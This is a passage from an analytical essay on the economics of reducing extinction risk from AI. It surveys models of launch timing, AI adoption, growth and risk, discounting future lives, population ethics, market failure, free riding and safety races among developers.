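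Some critics reject the framework itself. An online commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, although its calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that concern for existing people may be only one part of a sound ethical view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

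Even the paper's own assumptions give a strong reason to fund safety research. In a version that includes discounting, better lives after the launch and some aversion to gambling with years of life, Bostrom starts with a 50% risk. If research lowers that risk by 10% a year, people should wait 8.4 years and launch at a risk of 20.6%. If research lowers it by 50% a year, they should wait only 3.6 years and launch at 4.2%. Faster research shortens the wait by nearly five years and lowers the risk at launch by another 16 percentage points. Someone impatient for superintelligence should be willing to pay a great deal for that, although Bostrom doesn't estimate what it would cost.

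### Waiting to find out whether AI is harmful

In Bostrom's basic model, people know how dangerous AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns this only gradually. Each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or adopt AI, which improves faster. AI may turn out to have many harmful uses, and some sectors that adopt it won't be able to switch back.

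A planner should introduce AI in a sector when the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are what the sector produces with the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are the rates at which those technologies improve, and ρ is the discount rate. μ is the planner's current estimate of the chance that AI will prove harmful. If it is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which this becomes known, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The damage in a sector is d times the output AI produces there.

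Every year without a disaster lowers μ, so the planner introduces AI first where it would do the least damage and later elsewhere. To include dangers short of extinction, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, twice the median in a survey of AI experts. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to appear on average, that half of the sectors can't switch back to the old technology, and that the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With the old technology improving by 2% a year and a discount rate of 4%, their formula gives these shares of the economy that should be using AI.

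| Years without a disaster | AI improves by 2.6% a year | AI improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

The more powerful technology spreads slightly faster at first but then much more slowly, taking almost 60 years to reach every sector. The damage grows with AI's abilities, so a sector stuck with a fast-improving AI incurs more damage each year. Damage that starts at $1 a year, grows by 3.8% a year and is discounted at 4% adds up to $500 in today's money, compared with only $71 if it grows by 2.6%. The benefits of a fast-improving AI also last so long that missing a few early years loses relatively little of their total value.

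This result holds only if the damage is large. If the harm is smaller than the output AI produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt AI faster. The result also depends on how close AI's growth rate is to the discount rate. The model requires growth to stay below that rate, so it doesn't cover the growth of 10% or 30% a year that other economists consider for transformative AI.

The more serious problem for extinction is that slow adoption in this model limits the damage from a disaster but does not make one less likely. This makes sense for harms such as disinformation or unreliable software, where fewer users mean less harm. But if one superintelligent system could kill everyone, keeping AI out of schools and hospitals would protect nobody. Years without a disaster would also provide little reassurance if AI became dangerous only above a level of ability that no system had yet reached.

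Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use AI. They acknowledge that early use could increase the risk, but also that it could help people discover how to use AI safely, in which case a few experiments might be better than waiting.

In their model, if the share of sectors that can't switch back fell from a half to a quarter, the planner would have introduced the slower-improving AI in 73% of the economy after 30 years, instead of 29%. Spending on backup systems, or on keeping staff who can do the work without AI, would therefore let people enjoy its benefits sooner without accepting more danger.

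### When standing still is dangerous

Delay looks best if the world would be safe without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, do not assume that it would be. If dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, a society that stops developing remains exposed to them indefinitely. New technology can provide protection, and growth makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety.

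Increasing wealth can produce what economists call a Kuznets curve, which first rises and then falls. Pollution often follows this pattern because poor countries accept dirty air in return for growth and rich ones pay to clean it up.

The following formula illustrates how this could work for extinction risk:

hazard = h × A^a × (1 − s)^b

The hazard is the yearly chance of extinction, A is the level of technology and s is the share of output people give up for safety. Technology makes the world more dangerous at a rate set by a, and b sets how well safety spending works. As people become richer, they lose less utility by giving up consumption. Once they start paying for safety, and if the value they place on survival stays constant, the hazard changes in proportion to:

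A^(−(b − a)(θ − 1)/(θ + b − 1))

The hazard then falls as technology advances if θ is above 1 and b is larger than a. The table assumes that h = 0.1%, a = 1, b = 5 and θ = 2, and that people value survival at 50 years of today's consumption.

| Technology, as a multiple of today's | Output given up for safety | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.20% |
| 4 | 21% | 0.13% |
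| 16 | 50% | 0.05% |

The best plan in this example is to spend nothing on safety today and half of society's output on it later, so low spending is not always underinvestment.

Faster growth brings the peak of danger sooner but also gets people past it more quickly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same trade in an earlier version of the theory, by Aschenbrenner alone, as more risk per year but fewer risky years. Whether the trade is a good one depends on whether people actually pay for safety. With the numbers above, the chance of extinction over the next hundred years is:

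| | Technology grows 2% a year | Technology grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| People buy safety as they grow richer | 13% | 9% |
| Nobody buys safety | 27% | 74% |

Growth lowers the risk only because it leads people to spend more on safety, so it can't replace that spending. If markets and governments fail to respond, faster growth is disastrous.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's first version, from 2020. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, he objected that it makes consumption the source of the danger, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The later theory partly meets this objection, because risk can fall even if every new technology directly makes the world more dangerous. But that still depends on people being able to buy enough safety to outpace the new dangers. If b is smaller than a in the formula, they can't, and the hazard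 keeps rising.

Some dangers also arise only once, while people are introducing a technology, and end if people get through that period safely. Faster growth doesn't shorten such a danger, and may leave less time to prepare for it. If the lasting dangers add up to a total hazard of 0.004/g over all future years, where g is the growth rate, and haste in introducing new technologies adds 2g, the total is lowest when growth is about 4.5% a year. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, but above it they have to trade safety for further growth. If haste were ten times as dangerous, the safest growth rate would be only 1.4%.

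Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and could easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, called their paper timely because of the debate over whether slowing progress is responsible. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider technology as a whole, and most of the danger from superintelligence may come when people first build it.

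Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, as used by Shulman and Thornley, imply a combined risk of roughly 0.08% a year. If AI could remove all of it, each year of delay would add 0.08 percentage points of risk. People who care only about avoiding catastrophe should therefore keep waiting as long as another year lowers the risk from AI by more than that. If AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, safety research would have to cut that risk by about 1.6% of its current level each year to justify waiting.

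### Spending now or later

Safety work may also be more effective at some times than at others. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most once they can study the dangerous system itself, before anyone uses it widely. In one of his scenarios, safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year before the system exists. Afterwards, safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year. If the risk starts at 20%, pausing for a year before the system exists reduces it to 19%, while pausing for a year afterwards reduces it to about 11%.

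A society that can pause only once should therefore save the pause for later. An early pause that people come to see as pointless could also make them less willing to pause again. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to speed up at first and use the time gained for a pause near the end. But these results depend on rates of progress that he assumed, and a late pause would achieve much less if tests on the finished system were misleading.

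A similar argument applies to money. If a government invests $100 billion at a real return of 5%, it has $163 billion after ten years. If each dollar of safety work is then three times as effective, spending the money at that point achieves 4.9 times as much as spending the $100 billion now, but it achieves nothing if the catastrophe comes first. The government should therefore spend the money now only if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe within the ten years is above about 80%. Without the threefold gain in effectiveness, the threshold is about 39%.

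Spending more today can thus be worse than spending later, even when total spending is too low, so anyone claiming underinvestment needs to say when the money should be spent as well as how much. But some preparations have to start early, because money can't quickly end the shortage of researchers. Early research also does better in Gan's calculations. A government that plans to spend heavily near the end should already be training people and developing tests, or it will have little to spend the money on.

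According to *Book Review*, an online discussion of the 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, existential risk in that paper's model was the same whether spending was constant or followed the best possible schedule. That seems unlikely to hold for AI if safety research becomes much more effective once dangerous systems exist.

### Nobody controls the pace

All these recommendations assume that somebody can choose when AI arrives. Bostrom stresses that nobody has full control, and that a badly run pause could be worse than none. Developers might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could also advance suddenly when the pause ended.

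Bostrom is more hopeful about a pause by the leading company, which could use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause requires no new agency or treaty, and it ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks current leads are only a few months. But if risk falls by 70% a year, as he assumes, a lead of just under four months would still be enough to remove about 30% of it. A government ban or an international agreement could last longer, but it might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement.

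Competition puts firms and countries that hold back on AI at a disadvantage. As Growiec and Prettner note, a firm that wants people to make its decisions may have to hand those decisions to AI anyway, because rivals that do so can work faster and more cheaply. A country that stops its own laboratories while others continue delays the benefits of AI and may get little safety in return.

Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms could adopt AI much faster than the planner would. In one example, a firm bears only the square root of the damage it causes, so if it causes harm worth five times its output, it loses about 2.2 times its output. Their formula implies that after 30 years, firms would use the slower-improving AI in 92% of the economy, while the planner would allow 29%. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that firms ignore would correct this, but to set it, a government would need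 detailed knowledge of the damage. With less information, it could at least keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until AI had proved safer.

The draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) models competing teams instead of a planner. The teams may invest less in safety than a planner would, but trust between them improves the outcome, and so does a large lead. A team that is far enough ahead may be able to take every worthwhile precaution and still win. Policies that help rivals catch up could therefore make AI more dangerous, even if they have other benefits.

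Cheaper safety methods might not solve the problem either. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an online post about artificial general intelligence, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. If nobody would launch at a 30% risk and new safety methods cut it to 10%, a cautious planner might use the methods and keep waiting, but an ageing billionaire who hopes to live for centuries might launch at once and impose the remaining risk on everyone else.

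## Whether future people must count

If an AI launched too early killed everyone alive, it would also prevent anyone else from being born. Most of the calculations so far count only the deaths. The philosopher David Thorstad begins *High risk, low reward* with Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. With 8.2 billion people alive, the second war would kill 82 million more than the first, so an economist who adds up deaths would call it about 1% worse. Parfit thought it would be many times worse, because the survivors of the first war could have descendants.

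### One more generation

Jones takes a small step in Parfit's direction. To the value of survival for people now alive, V, he adds a term for future people:

W_F = N_F × V_F

N_F is the number of future people who count, as a multiple of the present population, and V_F is the average value of their lives. He sets N_F at 1, or one generation as large as today's population. He sets V_F at twice V, because V is the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life and a newborn has about twice as long to live. With these values, the best amount to spend rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%, and the remaining risk falls from 0.67% to 0.56%. In the simulations, average spending rises from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending falls from 33.1% to 15%.

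Jones describes this as equivalent to tripling the value of life, but tripling it in his equation gives only about 27%. Getting 29.5% requires a value of 495, which is 3.67 times the original 135. That total is the age-adjusted 135 for people now alive plus 360 for newborns, which is twice the unadjusted 180.

Counting future people matters more once the model includes the cost of all ten years of spending. In that corrected version, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero if only living people count. If one future generation also counts, the first dollar returns about $1.55 and the best amount is about 5% of GDP. Counting half a generation is enough for the first dollar to break even.

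Jones stops at one generation, but his equation also gives answers for more.

| Future generations counted | Best share of GDP, Jones's equation | Best share, counting all ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 29.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 49% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 68% |

In the last row, people would give up most of their income for a decade to lower the risk from 1% to only about 0.5%, because spending can't remove the other half of it.

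### The price of a life-year

Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often have far more than a thousand generations in mind. Beckstead, Singer and Wage note that the earth could remain habitable for another billion years, and call the loss of that future the worst aspect of extinction. Bostrom and Ord have made similar arguments. The best-known version is that the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives would be good on average, and the world is better if it contains more good lives.

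Matheny (2007) used this approach in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* to estimate the cost-effectiveness of preventing an asteroid impact that kills everyone. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a $20 billion defence system halves a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. If humanity would otherwise survive for 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion, extinction would destroy 16,000 trillion life-years. The system would save 8 billion life-years on average, at $2.50 each.

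The online post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* multiplies 7.6 billion people by an average of 32.5 remaining years to get 247 billion life-years. We can use this figure to see what the same system costs if only living people count.

| Whose lives count | Life-years that extinction destroys | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 247 billion | $162,000 |
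| Everyone for the next 1,000 years | 10 trillion | $4,000 |
| Everyone for the next 1.6 million years | 16,000 trillion | $2.50 |

If only living people count, the system fails both the $50,000 and the $100,000 thresholds for a year of healthy life. If future people count too, it passes both easily even if humanity lasts only another thousand years, so the decision doesn't depend on whether humanity will last a thousand years or a million.

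### Discounting money and discounting lives

Discounting can shrink these totals, but economists discount two different things. The standard formula for discounting future consumption, known as the Ramsey formula, is the one that links interest rates to growth, without the term for extinction risk:

r = ρ + θg

The term θg reflects growth. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will benefit them less. The other term, ρ, is pure time preference, which discounts welfare itself because it comes later. If the economy grows by 1.5% a year, θ is 2, and ρ is zero, then an analyst should discount consumption at 3% a year but should not discount welfare.

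Economic growth is a good reason to care less about giving future people money, but not to care less about whether they die. If consumption rises tenfold and θ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a hundredth of what it is today. But under the utility formula in Jones's earlier paper, people that rich would pay 115 times as much for a year of life. The two effects nearly cancel, so a year of life is worth 1.15 times what it is now. An analyst who discounts at 3% but keeps the value of a life at $10 million is therefore discounting future lives, perhaps without meaning to.

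Over a decade this makes little difference, but over 500 years it is decisive.

| Yearly rate | Lives in 500 years that equal one life today | Present value of a $10 million life |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 145 | $69,000 |
| 3% | 2.6 million | $3.81 |
| 5% | 39 billion | A fortieth of a cent |

Discounting future lives at 5% a year implies that a government should save one person today rather than save more than four times the world's present population 500 years from now.

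In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that pure time preference should be zero. He suggests that they may have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting and their relationship to the people affected. Parents have more reason to feed their own children than to feed strangers, and a generation might owe more to its children than to people born centuries later. One of Parfit's objections is that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms. Parents may favour their own children, but poisoning someone else's child is just as wrong as poisoning their own.

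Even a low rate greatly reduces the weight of the whole future. If the population stays constant and everyone lives for 80 years, everybody who will ever be born counts for this much compared with everybody now alive:

| Yearly discount on welfare | Weight of all future people, relative to living people |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25 times |
| 1% | 2.2 times |
| 3% | 0.6 times |
| 5% | 0.3 times |

Jones discounts by 1% a year and gives the single future generation he counts 2.7 times the weight of living people. At that rate, counting every future generation would give the future about the same weight. The total becomes astronomical only if the discount rate is very close to zero.

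### Whether it is a loss never to exist

A zero discount rate means a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live. It doesn't settle whether it is bad if that person never lives.

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, summed over everyone who ever exists, so each good life that extinction prevents is a loss. Beckstead and colleagues describe an opposing view, of a kind philosophers call person-affecting. On this view, creating people can't benefit them, however good their lives would be, so preventing extinction is valuable only for people who are alive or will exist anyway, and who may want children and grandchildren.

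The opposing view is appealing because someone who is never conceived isn't there to miss anything. Taken strictly, though, it implies that parents do nothing bad by conceiving a child who is certain to live in agony, because that child would otherwise not exist. Many people therefore think that misery is a reason not to create someone but happiness is no reason to create them, though it is hard to explain why only misery should count. The public may not share the belief about happiness. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which respondents tended to judge that creating happy people is good.

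Extinction could also be bad for reasons unrelated to the number of lives. Art and science would end, and people's projects would remain unfinished.

| View | What is lost in extinction | What it implies for spending |
|---|---|---|
| More good lives are always better | Every good life that would have followed | Almost unlimited, unless discounting or later dangers shrink the future |
| Creating people is no benefit | The remaining lives of people who exist anyway | The ordinary cost-benefit amount |
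| Only misery counts when creating people | The same, minus the future suffering that extinction prevents | Less than the ordinary amount, possibly nothing |
| Humanity's culture and projects matter in themselves | Lives, plus what people leave unfinished | More than the ordinary amount, but nobody has measured how much more |

Some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that future people exist. They could accept that societies spend too little on reducing AI risk and still want the money spent on making the future better rather than longer.

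Someone who is unsure which view is right can't easily compromise by averaging them. Suppose 3 quadrillion future lives are at stake and the total view has a 1% chance of being correct. Multiplying the two gives 30 trillion lives, more than 3,600 times the number of people alive, so averaging the views is almost the same as accepting the total view.

### An argument that proves too much

RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation that values every present and future life at only $50,000. Extinction would then cost $150 quintillion, which implies 3 quadrillion lives, and spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence would make economic sense. That is more than nine times the value of the world economy. The article contrasts this with Matheny's estimate that ordinary values of a statistical life would justify $16 billion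 to $32 billion a year, even if humanity expected to die out within a generation. (His estimate implies many more expected deaths from asteroids than the round numbers above.)

Governments could actually impose the burdens that Shulman and Thornley think no democracy would accept. For example, they could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that adds even slightly to the danger. They could also build self-sustaining colonies far underground, permanently cut off from everyone else, and train the residents to rebuild civilisation.

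They also criticise Matheny for counting all future lives in his cost-effectiveness calculation and then comparing the result with thresholds from standard cost-benefit analysis. Those thresholds are meant for benefits to living people. If governments funded every project that passed this test, most voters would find the total cost unacceptable.

In their view, longtermists would lose little by asking only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. That analysis already justifies funding many of the best projects, and each project funded makes the next one less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered virus infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would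 remove half a percentage point, but the second one adopted would remove only another quarter of a point.

Jones's model has the same pattern. The first 15.8% of GDP removes 0.33 percentage points of risk, and the further 13.7% that he recommends for the sake of one future generation removes only 0.11. But someone who accepts the total view has no reason to ignore those 0.11 points, which are worth more than 3 trillion lives if 3 quadrillion are at stake. Shulman and Thornley's argument is therefore persuasive about what democratic governments can do, but it doesn't show that the longtermist's moral premise is false.

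Cost-benefit analysis can also take account of concern for the future by including what citizens would willingly pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American would pay $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a small group might survive a catastrophe, even though few people alive today would ever benefit from them. The usual objection to counting concern for others is that those others must help to pay, but this doesn't apply here because future generations won't pay for the refuges.

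### If the danger never passes

Future people can add to the value of surviving AI only if nothing else kills humanity first. Thorstad's simplest model in *High risk, low reward* gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

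Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, which includes this century and everything expected after it. The gain is:

fr × v/r = fv

If the risk is the same every century, the value of halving it for this century doesn't depend on how high it is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but the future at stake is worth only five centuries. Halving a 2% risk adds one point, with fifty centuries at stake. Both reductions are worth half a century, and eliminating this century's risk would be worth at most one century.

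A constant risk of 20% per century reduces the value of the distant future as much as a welfare discount of about 0.22% a year would. People who think the world is very dangerous therefore have less reason to expect an astronomical benefit from making one century safer.

Thorstad finds that more generous assumptions add surprisingly little to the value of reducing risk if the risk stays at 20% per century. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 centuries at today's value. With a risk of 0.2% per century, it would be worth nearly 50,000. If value doesn't grow, even lowering the 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five ninths of a century.

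Even a few centuries of future life are a large benefit by the standards of a government budget, though. At the population of 7.6 billion used earlier, a century contains 760 billion life-years. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 38 billion life-years, compared with about 2.5 billion if only living people count. In Thorstad's model, the value of the reduction is not astronomical, but it is still about fifteen times its value to people now alive.

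### If the danger soon passes

Astronomical values return if humanity is going through a brief "time of perils". In Thorstad's second model, the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, q. The safe future is worth S = v(1 − q)/q to people who reach it, and the gain from lowering this century's risk by a fraction f is:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first part is always less than one century. The second is the additional chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. With r at 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk has these values, in centuries of human life:

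| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after a weekend, the person should do a lot to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time they have.

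He doubts that the risk will fall far enough. Technology will keep advancing, and those who appeal to growing wisdom rarely explain how it would make people safe. If nations united and acted for all of humanity, their joint government would represent about six times as many people as China or India does now, and about 24 times as many as the United States. Its reason to prevent extinction would grow by about the same factor, but he thinks the required change is far larger.

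Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one entity that can manage every other danger. This is a serious gap for a decision about AI. Even without such an entity, AI's own danger might come only once, as Jones assumes. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 3% (Ord's figure for engineered pandemics over the next hundred years) in every later one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would then add a third of a century to humanity's expected future, or about 250 billion life-years, which is a hundred times what living people would gain.

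Thorstad's critics also don't need to prove that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries in the first case and 160 in the second, for an average of about 16. This reply is strong if 10% is a reasonable estimate, but if the probability should be one in a billion, the argument becomes another version of Pascal's mugging.

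*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that advanced technology might create immense welfare in a short time, so the stakes could be enormous even if humanity is doomed in the long run. Similarly, a commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that each century could be more valuable than the last until civilisation reaches the limits of available energy. *Contra Thorstad* adds that there is some chance of infinite value, which would outweigh everything else. This last argument is unhelpful because almost any action might have some tiny chance of an infinite reward.

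Thorstad also questions how large future populations will be. Birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer, so people may never become as numerous as resources would allow. In the online discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, one participant replies that low fertility is unlikely to last, because natural selection favours people who have more children, and that future societies may create vast numbers of digital minds. Another objects that nobody has modelled how reducing risk now raises the chance of lasting safety. Preventing extinction in 2025 may only postpone it to 2026. That objection is weaker for a danger that arises once and then ends, but it applies to AI if every new generation of systems brings a similar risk.

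### What depends on the unborn

The case for a modest programme doesn't require concern for future people. If only American lives count, spending $30 billion a year for ten years breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 11,000. If Jones's one future generation also counts, the required reduction falls to about 1 in 42,000.

When every year's cost is counted, Jones's baseline supports spending several per cent of GDP for the sake of living people alone if the risk is 5% or 10%. If the risk is 1%, it supports spending that much only when future people are also given some weight.

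Decisions about delay depend even more on whether future people count. If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay has to lower extinction risk by more than 0.76 percentage points to save more living people than would die because of the wait. Counting one further generation of equal size halves that threshold to 0.38, since people born later lose little from a one-year wait. Counting a thousand generations lowers it to less than a thousandth of a point. Somebody who counts only living people may reasonably want AI soon, while a longtermist with the same forecasts would wait for almost any improvement in safety.

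The claim that almost any price is worth paying to make AI safer requires much stronger assumptions than the claim that far too little is spent. Future people must count almost as much as people alive today, however far in the future they live. It must be a loss if they never exist. Humanity must also have a fair chance of a long or extraordinarily good future if it survives AI.

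## Why markets and governments might spend too little

AI companies and governments have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, so if they spend too little on preventing one, something must be keeping them from spending more.

In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh lists five causes. People not yet born can't vote, bargain or sue. Each country can hope that others will pay for safety. Companies keep the profit from making AI more capable but share the benefit of making it safer with their rivals. Nobody knows how large the risk is. Finally, politicians get little credit for a disaster that never happens. He expresses the result as an inequality:

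MSB(M) > MPB(M)

A little more mitigation benefits society more than it benefits whoever pays for it, so the payer spends too little.

Two of the five causes are weaker than the others. The interests of the unborn create a shortfall in spending only if those interests count morally. Uncertainty about the risk could lead to too much spending as easily as too little. Leigh points out that policymakers may underestimate the danger, but he offers no evidence that they usually err in that direction.

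### Harm that developers don't pay for

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and has 10,000 employees, and a safety measure would lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If each life is valued at $10 million, the measure is worth $100 million to the owners as protection for their investment and another $10 million to the staff. It is worth $340 billion to all 340 million Americans, about 3,000 times as much as to the owners and staff combined. If the measure costs $1 billion, the company would lose money by adopting it, even though the benefit to the country would be 340 times the cost.

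Jones concludes that, without intervention, the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that another arrangement could make everyone better off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same mismatch for smaller harms. Companies have less reason to prevent damage that is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. Using an AI system to make fake intimate images, for example, harms the victim but usually not the system's developer.

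Developers don't collect all the benefits of AI either. If an AI system helps a scientist find a cure, patients may gain far more than the developer earns. Companies could therefore both build too little useful AI and spend too little on making it safe. That makes market failure a better argument for penalising danger than for discouraging AI in general.

Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. An AI-designed virus that killed 1% of Americans would cause $34 trillion of harm, counting only the deaths. A company worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt after paying about 3% of that. If such a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $340 billion a year, but the company expects to pay at most $10 billion. Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion a year and halves that chance. It would reduce the expected harm by $170 billion a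 year but the company's expected payments by at most $5 billion, so the company has no financial reason to take it.

A law could require insurance, but no insurer could pay $34 trillion, and after extinction there would be nobody to sue or collect. Liability works best for accidents that victims can trace to a company and whose damages the company can afford. Some companies also publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and they can't take them back. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, lists how to make developers bear the cost of such releases as an open question.

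Companies may also spend too little because they can copy each other's safety methods. Suppose a new method costs $3 billion to develop and would be worth $2 billion to each of three companies because it makes their products more reliable. The method is worth $6 billion in total, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $1 billion, and each would prefer to wait and copy it. If a rival's AI could kill a company's own staff, though, the company benefits when the rival copies its safety methods, so it has a reason to give them away. It may therefore pay for too little safety research and still publish what it finds.

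### What one country gains

Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so they would receive about 4% of the benefit of preventing extinction if every life counted equally. If the value of a life is instead proportional to income, and everyone else has a tenth of the average American income, the American share is about 30%.

The table applies the second method to a programme that costs $300 billion over ten years, ignoring discounting.

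| Fall in extinction risk | Benefit to the United States | Benefit to the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | $680 billion | $2,250 billion |
| 1 in 20,000 | $170 billion | $560 billion |
| 1 in 50,000 | $68 billion | $225 billion |

In the first case, the United States should fund the programme even if every other country benefits without contributing, because it would get back more than twice what it spends. In the second case, the United States would lose money by acting alone, but the world as a whole would gain. In the third case, nobody should fund the programme.

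A country with five million people and American incomes would gain only $10 billion in the first case, so it would never fund the programme alone. Free riding explains low spending by small countries well. It explains low spending by the United States less well, because it matters only if the programme lowers the risk by between about 1 in 38,000 and 1 in 11,000. If American policymakers turn down a programme that lowers the risk by more than about 1 in 11,000, they must disagree about the evidence or respond to other incentives.

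The calculation also assumes that other countries don't undo what the United States achieves. They might spend less on safety once Americans are paying for it, or speed up their own AI projects while American companies slow down.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can make developers take risks that they would all prefer to avoid. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

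A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If n teams have to choose without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, they end up at this level of safety:

s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

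Suppose two firms, with μ and e both equal to 1, start at a safety level of 80%. If one firm lowers its level to 79%, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because it faces one extra percentage point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger, so the firm cuts safety, and its rival has the same reason to do so. They stop at 50%, where the gain and loss from a further cut would be equal.

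At that point the chance of a disaster is 50%, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.25. It would have been 0.5 if both firms had kept to complete safety, so the race has halved each firm's expected payoff, even before counting any harm to the public.

The table uses the published formulas to show the chance of disaster in other races.

| Race | Firms know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
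|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two firms, enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two firms, capability range doubled | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five firms, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when firms are less hostile to each other. It is also safer when their capabilities vary more widely, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage. The race is more dangerous when firms know more about capabilities, because a firm that learns a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to take risks.

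*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about information, because its two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. If a firm can hide its progress, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes a mutual slowdown harder to maintain. AI companies make many decisions about many models, so this model seems closer to their situation than one in which each firm makes a single uninformed choice.

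*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each incentive contributes. In the main example, three companies race through the final stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3 points, where a point is roughly a percentage point of risk when the risk is small. About 7.5 points come from the wish to win, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other companies, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience.

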